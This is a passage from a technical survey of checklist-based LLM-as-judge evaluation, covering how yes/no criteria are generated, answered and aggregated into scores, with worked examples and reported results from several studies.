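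*Ask, Don't Judge* (Cho, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) presents BinEval, which uses a fixed prompt, called a meta-prompt, to turn any task prompt, such as one for summarizing news articles, into questions. According to NotesByLex's summary of the paper, *Decomposing LLM Judge Scores Into Yes/No Questions*, the model first rewrites the task prompt as an explicit list of requirements. It then turns each requirement into yes/no questions and groups them by the quality they test. A person can easily check the list of requirements for omissions before the model expands it into dozens of questions.

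But instructions leave a lot unsaid. A good lift notice might say when the lift will be back, or what residents who can't use the stairs should do, though nobody asked for either. *EVALAGENT* (Wadhwa, Sprague and colleagues, 2025) looks for such unstated criteria on the web. Given a request to draft an academic talk on coffee and research productivity, it searches for advice on academic talks rather than for the request itself. A model scores the pages for expertise and relevance, keeps the best five for each search and summarizes their advice. It then merges the summaries, rewrites them as criteria for this talk and ranks the criteria.

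Wadhwa and colleagues asked people how obvious the criteria were from the instruction and how useful they were for judging a response:

| Source of the criteria | Average number | Rated obvious | Usefulness (1 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the instruction, as InFoBench does | 6 | 96% | 2.94 |
| Asking a model for many criteria and ranking them | 30 | 78% | 2.67 |
| Advice from the web | 22 | 58% | 2.46 |
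| Criteria written or checked by people | 9 | 73% | 2.69 |

Splitting the instruction gives a short list of criteria, nearly all of which matter. But about a quarter of the human criteria were not obvious from the instruction, and splitting would miss most of those. The web criteria are much less obvious but also less useful on average, perhaps because general advice about talks doesn't always suit a particular talk. The full version of EvalAgent merges the web criteria with a model's own and ranks the combined list. That seems sensible, though someone still has to decide which criteria rank high enough to be requirements rather than suggestions.

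### From a reference answer and from the output

When there is a trusted answer to compare against, the sub-questions can come from its content. *Beyond Pointwise Scores* (Yu, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) does this for American legal questions with a method called DeCE. Legal editors write a reference answer in two parts. The first contains the information a good answer requires, and the second contains helpful but optional material, such as supporting cases. DeCE then makes two lists.

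The recall list measures what the output left out. Claude 3.5 Sonnet turns the required part of the reference answer into questions, and the judge uses them to check the output. In an example on medical malpractice in Minnesota, one question is whether the output explains that an expert affidavit must accompany the summons. The output meets three of the four criteria, so its recall is 0.75.

The precision list is used to find statements the output should not have made. The model lists the claims, rules and legal authorities in the output, with instructions to extract only what is there and not to comment on what is missing. The judge then decides whether the reference answer supports each item. In the Minnesota example, the reference answer supports four of the six items, so precision is 0.67.

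Each list catches errors that the other misses, because recall questions don't cover an invented court case that nobody thought to ask about, and precision questions don't cover omissions. For example, a list made from a lift notice without a phone number has no question about the number. FActScore makes its questions only from the output, so it also misses omissions. The model that wrote the output can influence the list too, since padding a biography with safe facts adds easy yeses. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that DeCE's precision counts a correct legal authority as unsupported if the editors didn't list it, and legal questions often have several valid authorities.

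Claims taken from an output also need rewriting so that each can be checked on its own. For example, "She won it twice" should become "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize twice." The prompt in *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability* (2026) therefore bans words such as "it" and "this" from extracted claims.

Of these methods, DeCE has the largest expert review of machine-written questions. Legal experts reviewed all 979 recall criteria for 224 questions, and they modified 117 (12%), rejected 7 and added 20. Yu and colleagues conclude that experts need only a light-touch role. That is fair for single criteria, but the experts accepted the full list unchanged for only 54.5% of the questions. They may also have missed criteria that should have been added, because a bad criterion is easier to notice than a missing one.

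The experts fixed the sub-questions in three ways. They split compound questions, such as one that covered both statutory requirements and supporting case law. They made vague questions more specific, for example by adding when a court applies the "substantial evidence" standard. They also loosened questions that were too rigid, such as one that accepted only two named court cases, to which they added "or another relevant case" that establishes the same principles.

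### From sample outputs

A list written before anyone has seen an output can turn out to be useless for telling outputs apart. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, address this with Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD):

1. A model reads the instruction and eight sample responses, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and proposes criteria.
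2. If more than two of the eight responses meet a criterion, the model splits it into finer ones.
3. One filter discards criteria that favour the responses of a weak model, Llama 3 8B, over those of GPT-4o. Another discards criteria that largely repeat existing ones.
4. The loop repeats until the number of rejected proposals passes 15.

On one benchmark, the lists grew from an average of 7.4 criteria to about 20, with more criteria for more complicated tasks. The first filter is crude, because a stronger model isn't better in every respect. If GPT-4o tends to ramble, the filter could throw out a good criterion about brevity.

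Shen and colleagues tested the lists by having GPT-4o pick the better of two responses. JudgeBench contains difficult pairs on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, and PPE contains pairs that people compared in a chat service. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

| How GPT-4o chose | JudgeBench | PPE |
|---|---|---|
| No criteria | 55.6 | 67.1 |
| Criteria from the instruction alone | 42.9 | 55.2 |
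| Criteria from the instruction and sample responses | 66.8 | 64.7 |
| RRD with equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 |

The 42.9% accuracy is strange because random guessing would get 50%. Shen and colleagues blame generic criteria that add noise or distract the judge, but noise alone shouldn't push accuracy below 50%. Ties might explain the rest. If both responses pass every question, the list gives no preference, and the scoring may have counted that as an error.

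Zhou and Tan got much better results with TICK, which also generates its questions from the instruction alone. On 100 pairs from another benchmark, the preferred response scored higher in 75, lower in 10 and the same in 15. Their models were newer (GPT-5 mini wrote the questions and GPT-5 answered them), and their pairs may have been easier. The kind of task probably matters too. When two responses to a mathematics problem differ only in whether the result is right, a list written without knowing the result can at best include "Is the answer correct?", and the judge still has to solve the problem to answer it.

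Sample outputs don't always help. Zhou and Tan also tried a contrastive method, in which a model first writes responses of varying quality and then writes questions that separate the good from the bad. It got 70 of the same 100 pairs right and 16 wrong, and tied on 14, which was no better than TICK.

*SESSE* (2026) instead derives its questions from the judge's mistakes. The judge compares pairs of responses for which the right choice is known. When it chooses wrongly, it writes a conditional question of the form "if this condition holds, which response is better in this respect?", with "not applicable" as a possible answer. The method then groups the questions by theme and merges near-duplicates. These are comparisons rather than yes/no questions, but the same idea could work for a checklist. The method needs examples with trusted labels, which many people who use a model for grading don't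 have.

### Faults that are hard to notice

Trivial questions raise every score. Suppose two lift notices score 1/4 and 3/4, and someone adds four questions that every notice passes, such as whether it is in English. The scores become 5/8 and 7/8, which halves the gap between them. If every output is scored with the same list, the order of the outputs and their correlation with human ratings stay the same, so the usual tests can't detect the problem. The inflation matters when there is a pass mark, or when each input has its own list and some lists have more easy questions than others.

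*KWBench* (2026), which tests whether models recognize problems in professional work without being told about them, has a useful check for criteria that are too easy. Before scoring anything, the task writer lists the errors that a weak response would probably make. A response with those errors should fail at least one mandatory criterion. RRD splits easy questions instead, which suits choosing between responses but can be wrong for an absolute score. If all eight sample notices apologize, the model might replace question 3 with one about whether the apology comes first. A good notice that apologizes later would then fail, even though nobody required the apology to come first.

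Repeated runs can also produce different lists. DeCE generates its criteria at a temperature of 0.3, which adds some randomness, because Yu and colleagues wanted broader coverage. A second run might leave out a criterion that the first included. For the lift notice, omitting the phone-number question can change a score from 0.75 to 1.0. The simplest remedy is to write the list once, save it and use it for every output under comparison. This isn't possible when lists are made from the outputs, because each output has its own. In KWBench, several models draft criteria and a person chooses among them, so that the list doesn't depend on what one model overlooks.

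Models could also check the lists, but they are not very good at it. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, sort rubric faults into nine types, including compound, redundant and missing criteria, subjective wording, excessive rigidity and criteria that a response can satisfy without doing the task well. They damaged 60 expert-written rubrics in eight of these ways, changing half the criteria each time, and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the fault or say there was none. It was right 56.7% of the time. It recognized only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound, although some of those may have had real faults.

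A simple classifier that used 17 numerical measurements of each rubric identified the fault 75% of the time. But it had a large advantage, because its input was the change from the undamaged original, which the author of a new checklist doesn't have. One measurement, the rubric's average relevance score, was also misleading. It rose by 1.5 standard deviations when Aich and colleagues merged several criteria into one, because a merged criterion covers more of the task. Anyone who selects questions by average relevance will therefore tend to choose compound ones.

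### How finely to split

How a text is split into claims affects its score, even when no one disputes which parts are true. In the sentence "Marie Curie was a Polish-born physicist who won a Nobel Prize in 1904", only the year is wrong. The sentence scores 1/2 if it is split into two claims, one about who she was and one about the prize, but 3/4 if it is split into four (she was born in Poland, she was a physicist, she won a Nobel Prize, she won one in 1904). Two FActScores are therefore comparable only if both texts were split by the same procedure.

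Finer splitting also gives more partial credit, which is not always what a reader wants. Splitting question 1, about the lift, into one question about the closure and one about the day raises the score of a notice that wrongly names Wednesday from 3/4 to 4/5, though that notice is arguably worse than no notice. *From Structure to Validity* has a model split criteria so that every part is necessary to the whole. If every part is necessary, a notice with the wrong day fails the original requirement, but a plain share of yeses still gives it half the credit for that requirement.

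There isn't much evidence on the best level of detail. RRD beat the unsplit lists made from sample responses by 3.2 percentage points on JudgeBench (about 11 of its 350 pairs) and by 6.5 on the much larger PPE. But RRD also filters its criteria, so we can't attribute the whole gain to splitting. CheckEval's gain of 0.02 from augmentation suggests that extra questions soon stop helping once the list covers the main points.

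Some judgements may not split well into sub-questions. Relevance was the quality BinEval judged least well on SummEval, and NotesByLex suggests that such a broad judgement is hard to split into independent checks. A summary can mention only important points and still leave out the most important one. To notice that, the judge has to weigh the article's points against one another, and more questions about single points don't make it do so.

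## Answering each sub-question

To answer a sub-question, the judge usually needs the task, the output and the question, and sometimes a reference answer. For the lift notice, it would get the request for a notice, the notice and the question "Does the notice apologize?" It returns a verdict, which at its simplest is "yes" or "no".

Many prompts add rules for borderline cases. The judge in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) handles one criterion at a time and should count a criterion with several requirements as met only when the output meets all of them. But if the criterion lists examples after "such as" or "including", the output doesn't need to contain every example. Without the second rule, if a notice mentions only the stairs, a judge could defensibly answer either yes or no when asked whether it suggests alternatives "such as the stairs or the goods lift".

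### Reasons and partial answers

The judge can answer each sub-question with just a verdict or write something before it. Lee and colleagues collect only yes/no answers, while the judge in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* writes a critique before each verdict. A prompt could also request a quotation from the output, so that a reader can see, for example, which words the judge counted as an apology. Zhou and Tan make written reasoning optional in their library.

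Reasons make verdicts easier to check but not necessarily more accurate. In *RocketEval*, Wei, Wen and colleagues (2025) had small models rate chat replies directly and compared the results with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ratings. Qwen2-7B agreed with Claude on 42.8% of comparisons when it gave only a score, 45.3% when it wrote its own analysis first, and 60.3% when it read an analysis by GPT-4o. The small model couldn't write a good analysis itself, though it could use one. A narrow yes/no question needs less analysis than an overall rating, so reasoning may help even less there.

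Some outputs only partly meet a criterion. For example, a notice that says "we know this is annoying" comes close to apologizing. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), language-model judges agreed with experts on 89% to 98% of the criteria that the experts marked as not met, but on only 22% to 49% of those they marked as met. According to the paper, this is likely because judges and experts treat partial fulfilment differently. If so, a strict judge would answer no when asked whether the notice apologizes, where a person would answer yes.

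In two studies, judges agreed with people less when they could choose a third verdict, "partly". *ResearchRubrics* (2025) tested both formats on long research reports and measured agreement by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each type of verdict equal weight. Agreement was 0.72 to 0.76 with two verdicts and 0.53 to 0.57 with three. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), which covers 3,695 judgements, agreement was also higher with two verdicts for all three judges. The *DRBench Pro* judge can still answer "partially satisfied", but the scoring counts that as not satisfied.

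*ResearchRubrics* concludes that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell outputs apart. The figures don't really show that, because agreement is easier with fewer options. If all verdicts are equally common, random guessing gets a macro-F1 of 0.50 with two options and 0.33 with three. That difference of 0.17 is nearly as large as the average gap between the two formats, 0.19. Merging "partly" with "no" also hides some disagreements without resolving them. When a question gets many "partly" answers, it probably needs rewording or splitting.

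"Not applicable" is easier to justify. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) includes a criterion about how a chatbot recovers from its errors, which nobody can judge in a conversation without errors. Forcing a yes or no would raise or lower the chatbot's score without any evidence. Judges don't seem to overuse the option, since the three main language models in that study each declined to judge only 12 to 29 times in about 5,000 verdicts.

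### The probability of yes

A hard yes/no verdict discards the judge's uncertainty. Applying UniEval's formula, P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)), to each checklist question preserves it. Suppose the four questions about a lift notice get 0.60, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.55. With hard verdicts, all four count as yes and the notice scores 1.0, but averaging the four values gives 0.75.

The difference matters most for small models, whose verdicts are unstable. When Wei and colleagues sampled each answer three times, Qwen2-1.5B contradicted itself on more than half of the questions. RocketEval therefore uses probabilities, and gets its questions from a stronger model:

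1. GPT-4o reads a user's query and a reference reply, and writes five to ten yes/no questions.
2. A small model answers each question in a separate call, and the formula gives a value for each.
3. The score is the average of these values.
4. If some replies already have trusted scores, a predictor fitted to those scores adjusts the average.

One query is about the stresses in a pressurized cylinder. The first question on its checklist is whether the reply uses the right formula and gets a radial stress of −5 MPa. A small model that couldn't solve the problem can still look for −5 MPa. But if GPT-4o gets the answer wrong, the small model will mark down replies that get it right.

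The fitted predictor in step 4 averages many decision trees. The final score is (1 − α) × the plain average + α × the prediction, where α is larger when the trusted scores are spread evenly over the scale. In the cylinder example, the radial-stress question gets a weight of 0.296 and a simpler one about the inner radius gets 0.069. With equal weights, each of the seven questions would get 0.143.

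Wei and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.965 with human preferences when the judge is Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters. The correlation compares two rankings of 12 chat models, not scores for single answers. One ranking uses each model's average score over 1,024 user queries, and the other comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two replies. The rankings agree on the order of 62 of the 66 pairs of models. The models were fairly easy to rank because the researchers chose ones with clearly different Arena ratings. When the same judge gave direct ratings without any analysis, the correlation was 0.888.

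The result is much weaker for individual replies. When people compared two replies to the same query, Gemma-2-2B's checklist scores matched their choice 57.9% of the time, with ties allowed. Random choices would match 33.3% of the time, people agreed with one another 64.7% of the time, and GPT-4o's direct ratings agreed with people 66.6% of the time. Using the fitted predictor lowered Gemma-2-2B's agreement slightly, to 57.3%, and left its ranking correlation at 0.965.

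Replacing probabilities with hard verdicts lowered agreement on individual comparisons for all 13 small judges, by 11 percentage points on average. The drop was 25 points for Qwen2-1.5B but 0.6 for the larger Mistral-Nemo. Ties may explain part of the drop, because two replies can easily get the same number of yeses on a short checklist, while their average probabilities will usually differ. Gemma-2-2B's ranking of the 12 models had the same correlation with probabilities and with hard verdicts.

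The cost saving depends on how often the checklists are reused. Wei and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o costs $3.40 to rate one model's replies to the 1,024 queries. With RocketEval, writing the checklists costs $2.87 once, and answering them with Gemma-2-2B costs about 2.5 cents per model tested. Testing a single model therefore saves almost nothing. For 1,000 tests, GPT-4o costs $3,400 and RocketEval costs $27.70, a 123-fold difference, well above the advertised 50-fold. But direct ratings by GPT-4o mini would cost $200, only about seven times as much as RocketEval.

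### One question per call, or all at once

The main argument for separate calls is the halo effect, in which one impression influences every answer. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described it in human ratings in 1920. A judge that rates the tone of a lift notice as friendly might also answer "yes" when asked whether the notice apologizes, even if it doesn't.

Judges show something like this. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measures how strongly a judge's scores for different traits of an essay still correlate after a statistical model accounts for the essay's quality and the judge's severity. The correlation averaged 0.26 across 12 judges and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. Human raters' scores showed almost no such correlation on one set of essays and a correlation of 0.26 on another, so the judges resembled the more halo-prone group. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) also reports that judges give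 similar scores to different qualities even when some are objectively weaker, and that judging each quality separately can reduce the problem.

The order of criteria can also affect scores. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), judges rated several criteria in one prompt, and reordering them significantly shifted scores in 58 of 60 tests. The largest shift in the average rating was 0.80 points on a five-point scale.

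A model's earlier answers can affect its later ones because they become part of the text it continues from. Wei and colleagues filled in all the earlier answers on a checklist as "yes", then as "no", and looked for changes in the next verdict. Changes became more common as the number of earlier answers grew, especially with smaller models. *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports a similar effect when a judge grades several separate items in one prompt. Even a majority vote over fifteen random batches differed from the one-at-a-time verdicts on 8.4% to 17.8% of decisions.

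This evidence favours separate calls, but the effect on the final scores seems to be small. In a pilot, Lee and colleagues found no noticeable difference in performance between asking one question at a time and asking several together, so they grouped related questions, though they give no figures for the comparison. When Wei and colleagues let small judges see their own earlier verdicts, agreement with people fell for 10 of 13 judges, but the average drop across all 13 was only about 1.5 points. Human ratings can also show a halo effect, so a judge with the same bias may match them better.

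Separate calls can also be expensive. CheckEval has 113 questions for each of SummEval's 1,600 summaries, so asking them separately would take about 181,000 calls, each containing a news article. Lee and colleagues grouped the questions and paid about $22 to score all the summaries with GPT-4o, or 1.4 cents per summary. Scoring them cost $1.30 with GPT-4o mini and $66 with GPT-4 Turbo.

### Decision models and language models

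Rao and Callison-Burch tested separate and joint answering on a much larger scale. They gave five judges the same 5,003 pairs, each a text and one criterion, and compared the verdicts with human judgements. Three judges are language models from their vendors' cheaper ranges: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The other two, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, are decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text.

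The pairs come from nine panels, or sets of human-judged texts, from seven benchmarks. About a third of the pairs have yes/no criteria, and the rest use ordered levels, such as 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that matched the human label when the language models judged one criterion per call.

| Panel | Answers | Jev | Decider | Luna | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
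| RiceChem (chemistry answers) | Yes/no | 81.0 | 80.3 | 77.8 | 76.1 | 79.2 |
| HealthBench (health chatbot replies) | Yes/no | 77.1 | 75.4 | 70.4 | 79.6 | 76.4 |
| ELLIPSE (learners' essays) | 5 levels | 13.4 | 47.1 | 14.1 | 29.8 | 15.0 |
| FED (single chatbot turns) | 3 levels | 56.2 | 50.1 | 57.7 | 60.6 | 59.5 |
| FED (whole conversations) | 3 levels | 48.6 | 41.1 | 46.7 | 56.9 | 46.9 |
| HelpSteer2 (assistant replies) | 5 levels | 48.6 | 63.1 | 39.2 | 54.6 | 46.8 |
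| LFQA (long answers to questions) | 3–4 levels | 68.7 | 69.5 | 71.6 | 67.4 | 65.0 |
| USR (Topical-Chat replies) | 3 levels | 62.0 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 65.6 | 58.8 |
| USR (PersonaChat replies) | 3 levels | 56.4 | 57.8 | 60.6 | 60.6 | 57.8 |

In 27 comparisons with the language models, Jev was significantly better in four and worse in four, and three of its four wins were on the yes/no panels. The Decider was better in eight and worse in five. Its lead on HelpSteer2 may be partly due to training on labels from that benchmark. Jev's 5,003 verdicts cost $0.063 in total, while the language models cost 29 to 325 times as much.

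The very low scores on ELLIPSE are partly an artefact of rounding. Nearly half of its human labels were averages halfway between two levels, and Rao and Callison-Burch rounded these up, while most of the judges graded more harshly than people. Even the human raters matched one another only 51.4% of the time.

The language models also judged all the rubric criteria for a text in one call. The table compares this with judging one criterion per call.

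| | Luna | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost, one criterion per call | $1.84 | $20.59 | $4.18 |
| Total cost, whole rubric per call | $1.01 | $11.52 | $3.40 |
| Accuracy change with whole rubric, RiceChem (points) | −0.9 | +0.7 | +2.2 |
| Accuracy change with whole rubric, HealthBench (points) | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Verdicts that differ between the two modes | 24.3% | 11.6% | 22.6% |
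| Verdicts that differ when whole-rubric calls are repeated | 13.8% | 7.4% | 12.1% |

Separate calls were no more accurate on the yes/no panels. Across all nine panels, only two changes in accuracy remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and both were gains of about six points on ELLIPSE from judging the whole rubric. Individual verdicts changed more often than when the same calls were repeated, but about as many changed for the better as for the worse. The choice could therefore affect a single text's score while barely changing an average over many texts. The two sets of runs were eight days apart, so model updates may account for some of the changed verdicts.

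Scoring whole rubrics at once took about a fifth as many calls, but costs fell by only 19% to 45%, because the judge still writes an explanation for every criterion. A different prompt order could narrow this cost gap further. Providers often charge less for the opening of a prompt if they have recently processed the same opening, but here the criterion came before the text, so each call incurred the full price of the text again. RocketEval puts the question last, which lets all the questions about one reply share a cached opening.

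More reasoning hardly helped. High effort cost 25% more than medium effort for Luna, 33% more for DeepSeek and 108% more for Gemini, but no judge's overall accuracy changed by more than half a point from its main run. Rao and Callison-Burch never switched reasoning off, so their results don't show whether a judge needs any.

More expensive models weren't reliably better either. GPT-5.6 Terra cost eight times as much as Luna and was 2.1 points more accurate, but only 0.5 points more accurate with ELLIPSE excluded. DeepSeek V4 Pro was 3.4 points more accurate than its cheaper counterpart, or 1.5 points with ELLIPSE excluded. Gemini 3.1 Pro cost three times as much as Gemini Flash and was 1.8 points less accurate. Two of these three models are older than their cheaper counterparts and none is a flagship, so the strongest models might still do better.

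### Wrong in the same places

If three judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, a majority vote on yes/no questions is right 89.6% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote is right 80% of the time. The judges in this study were much closer to the second case. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven panels with ordered levels and looked at the language models' verdicts on the same pairs. Of those 252 verdicts, 96.0% repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors had been independent. For the Decider's most confident errors, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Models run at high effort and more expensive models still repeated most of the errors.

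A jury that took the median of the three language models' verdicts never reliably beat the most accurate single judge. Letting a decision model answer first and pass its uncertain cases to a language model didn't help much either. With the three cheaper language models, this gained at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even when the researchers chose the confidence threshold using the human labels. It did save money, and on RiceChem, Jev backed by a language model matched the best language model for 6.6% of its cost.

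The judges may not always have been at fault. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on panels with several human raters, 62 were on pairs where the raters disagreed with each other. The raters also worked from each benchmark's instructions, while the judges read criteria that Rao and Callison-Burch had written or adapted for the panels with ordered levels. The judges may therefore share a reasonable reading of the criteria that differs from the raters'. If so, clearer criteria would help more than extra judges, because errors the judges share would not cancel out in the total score.

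## Turning the answers into a number

The 90-word lift notice names the right day, apologizes and gives a phone number, but it breaks the 60-word limit. Suppose the building manager gives the four criteria different weights: 5 points for announcing the closure on the right day, 3 for the length, 1 for the apology and 1 for the phone number. The verdicts are yes, no, yes and yes. Here are the results under different aggregation rules, where v is a verdict (1 for yes, 0 for no), w is a weight and p is the judge's probability of yes.

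| Rule | Formula | Score of the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Share of yeses | (v₁ + … + vₙ) / n | 0.75 |
| Weighted share | (w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ) | 0.70 |
| Points with penalties | (points earned − penalties) / points available | 0.30 after a 4-point penalty |
| All must pass | v₁ × v₂ × … × vₙ | 0 |
| Required items | weighted share if all required verdicts are yes, otherwise 0 | 0.70 if only the closure is mandatory, 0 if the length is |
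| Precision (P) and recall (R) | 2PR / (P + R) | 0.77 if P = 0.80 |
| Mean probability of yes | (p₁ + … + pₙ) / n | 0.80 for the probabilities given below |

Equal weights are the most common choice. Of the ten published pipelines in the library by Zhou and Tan, six use the plain share by default, three use a weighted share with weights from 0 to 100, and RocketEval uses probabilities. For the 90-word notice, weighting lowers the score only slightly, from 0.75 to 0.70. Equal weights also give 0.75 to a notice with the wrong day and to one without an apology, but weighting gives the first 0.50 and the second 0.90.

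A penalty subtracts points for something an output should not contain. HealthBench, for example, has criteria with negative points. If the notice also falsely claims that the stairs are closed, a 4-point penalty leaves 7 − 4 = 3 points out of 10. Penalties can push a total below zero, and if the designer raises negative totals to zero, all the outputs that had them tie.

*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) instead reverses the question, so that an answer earns points for avoiding a mistake. The benchmark tests how models handle unsolved biomedical questions, such as whether therapies aimed at the brain's waste-clearance system can slow Alzheimer's disease. One criterion there is that the answer must not claim such a therapy is proven. Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 3 and receives a verdict of 1, 0.5 or 0. The score is the weighted average of the verdicts, so it always lies between 0 and 1.

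Reversing the question is not equivalent to a penalty. If "makes no false claims" becomes a fifth criterion for the lift notice, worth 4 points, the 90-word notice gets 11/14 = 0.79 without the false claim and 7/14 = 0.50 with it. The false claim now lowers the score by 0.29 instead of 0.40. A blank sheet also gets 0.50, because it is under 60 words and makes no false claims. Jeong counts a question as solved at 0.5, though OpenBioRQ also has criteria that a blank answer can't meet, such as mentioning a key fact or citing real evidence. It helps to score an empty output before using any checklist, to see how many points it gets.

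The all-must-pass rule gives a notice with one small fault the same score as a blank sheet. A compromise is to make only some items required. If only the closure is required, a notice with the wrong day gets 0 and the 90-word notice keeps its 0.70. This probably reflects how people would use the notice, since one with the wrong day doesn't help them much, even if it is polite and concise.

Precision and recall need two lists, as in the legal method DeCE. Suppose the four criteria are the recall list, so R = 0.75. Suppose also that the manager's request supports four of the five statements in the notice, so P = 0.80. The formula in the table is F1, the harmonic mean of the two, which stays close to the lower one. An output with perfect precision but a recall of 0.10 gets an F1 of 0.18, while an ordinary average would give it 0.55. F1 doesn't show whether an output left things out or made things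 up, so it is better to report precision and recall alongside it.

Before any reweighting, RocketEval's score is the mean of the judge's probabilities. If the judge gives 0.95, 0.40, 0.90 and 0.95, with the 0.40 reflecting its uncertainty about whether the notice is over 60 words, the score is 0.80.

### Questions that depend on other questions

A notice without a phone number can't have the correct phone number, so asking about both can produce nonsense. Cho, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Davidsonian Scene Graph*, address this problem for images, where the task is to check whether a generated picture matches its text prompt. Models that answer questions about pictures can deny that there is a motorcycle and then confirm that the motorcycle is blue. The method works like this:

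1. A language model splits the prompt into its smallest facts.
2. It turns each fact into a yes/no question.
3. It lists which questions depend on which. "Is the motorcycle blue?" depends on "Is there a motorcycle?"
4. A second model answers the questions about the picture. After a no, the method skips every question that depends on it.

The prompt "a blue motorcycle parked by paint chipped doors" gives about five questions: is there a motorcycle, is it blue, are there doors, is their paint chipped, and is the motorcycle next to them? Suppose the picture shows a blue car next to chipped doors. A model might answer no to the first question but yes to the rest, including those about the motorcycle's colour and position, for a score of 4/5 = 0.80. Skipping those two questions leaves two yeses. If skipped questions count as no, which is how Cho, Hu and colleagues handle them, the score is 2/5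 = 0.40. If they are left out of the total, it is 2/3 = 0.67.

Counting skipped questions as no is a hidden form of weighting. Three of the five points now depend on the motorcycle, which seems fair for the main object in the picture. But if the model fails to detect a motorcycle that is there, the mistake lowers the score by 0.60 instead of 0.20. Duplicate questions also add hidden weight, and Cho, Hu and colleagues tried to remove them too. On 30 prompts, experts judged 97.5% of the questions unique, compared with 65.4% for TIFA, an earlier method.

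The scores had a Spearman correlation of about 0.57 with people's ratings of the pictures when a model called PaLI answered the questions, compared with 0.43 for TIFA's questions. When InstructBLIP answered, TIFA was slightly ahead, at 0.46 to 0.44. The two methods differ in their questions as well as in the skipping, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the dependencies.

### Giving the verdicts back to the judge

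An alternative to these formulas is to put the verdicts into a new prompt and have the judge choose an overall rating. Unlike a formula, the judge could reasonably treat 90 words as harmless on a noticeboard, or detect that the notice doesn't say when the lift will be back.

But this is direct rating again, with the verdicts as notes, so nobody could recompute the number from them. In *HD-EVAL*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) object on related grounds to having the model merge the partial scores. They argue that the model's own biases affect the result and that it has no information about how people would weigh the parts.

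*HelloBench* (Que, Duan and colleagues, 2024), which measures how well models write long texts, comes close to a test. GPT-4o grades each text with a short checklist, using five levels from 0 to 1 instead of yes and no. On summaries, the plain average of these grades had a Spearman correlation of 0.257 with people's overall scores. The correlation was 0.154 when GPT-4o was given the same checklist but gave only an overall rating, and 0.081 when it gave an overall rating without the checklist.

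The test is imperfect because the rating prompt contained the questions but no answers to them, so GPT-4o may never have worked through the list. Que and colleagues also may not have compared the methods on the same texts. If they had, the correlation of 0.257 should have a lower p-value than the correlation of 0.154, but its p-value is higher. The figures would fit about 700 summaries for the two kinds of rating and about 230 for the checklist average.

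### How wrong verdicts change the score

Even the best formula inherits the judge's mistakes, and two short calculations show what it does with them. For the first, let q be the share of criteria that an output really meets. The judge answers yes to a met criterion with probability s and to an unmet one with probability f. Met criteria then add sq to the average score and unmet ones add f(1 − q):

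expected score = sq + f(1 − q) = f + (s − f)q

With s = 0.95 and f = 0.20, an output with a true share of 0.9 gets 0.875 on average, and one with a true share of 0.5 gets 0.575, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.4 to 0.3. The average score is 0.95 for a true share of 1 and 0.20 for a true share of 0. The same formula holds for a weighted share if s and f are the same for every question.

Asking more questions doesn't help here, since every question has the same bias. If s and f have been estimated by checking a sample of verdicts by hand, the formula q = (score − f)/(s − f) corrects the bias on average. For a score of 0.875, this gives 0.675/0.75 = 0.9. Without such a sample, a score of 0.875 doesn't mean that the output meets 87.5% of the criteria, and a pass mark of 0.9 may require an output to meet more than 90% of them.

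If s and f are the same for all outputs, the expected scores stay in the right order. They may not if one writer is better at sounding right. Suppose a polished output meets 60% of its criteria and gets an undeserved yes on 40% of the rest, while a plain one meets 70% and gets an undeserved yes on 10% of the rest. With s = 0.95 for both, the polished output scores 0.73 and the plain one 0.695, even though the plain one meets more criteria.

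The picture study has a real example of compressed scores. Cho, Hu and colleagues had both people and PaLI answer the questions about pictures from three image generators:

| Image generator | People's answers | PaLI's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 59.1 | 80.5 |
| A variant of Muse | 63.1 | 83.4 |
| A variant of Imagen | 66.2 | 83.9 |

The order is the same, but PaLI's scores are about 20 points higher and the gap between best and worst shrinks from 7.1 points to 3.4. PaLI's answers matched people's on 73.8% of questions. Together, these figures imply that s is roughly 0.95 and f roughly 0.62, ignoring any effect of skipped questions and of averaging by prompt. By this estimate, PaLI seldom missed something that was there, but it also answered yes well over half the time when the thing asked about was absent. It did worst on writing in pictures. If a picture contained any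 text, PaLI almost always answered that the text was right.

Judges can also be too strict. If s were as low as it was for the judges in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, a perfect output would score less than 0.50 on average.

Verdict errors affect the result much more under the all-must-pass rule. With s = 0.95 and independent errors, a perfect output passes a four-question list 81% of the time (0.95⁴) and a 20-question list only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). A notice with one fault out of four passes 17% of the time (0.95³ × 0.20). This rule, like any rule with many required items, works better with a short list of questions that the judge rarely gets wrong.

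### Why a long checklist can be less precise than it looks

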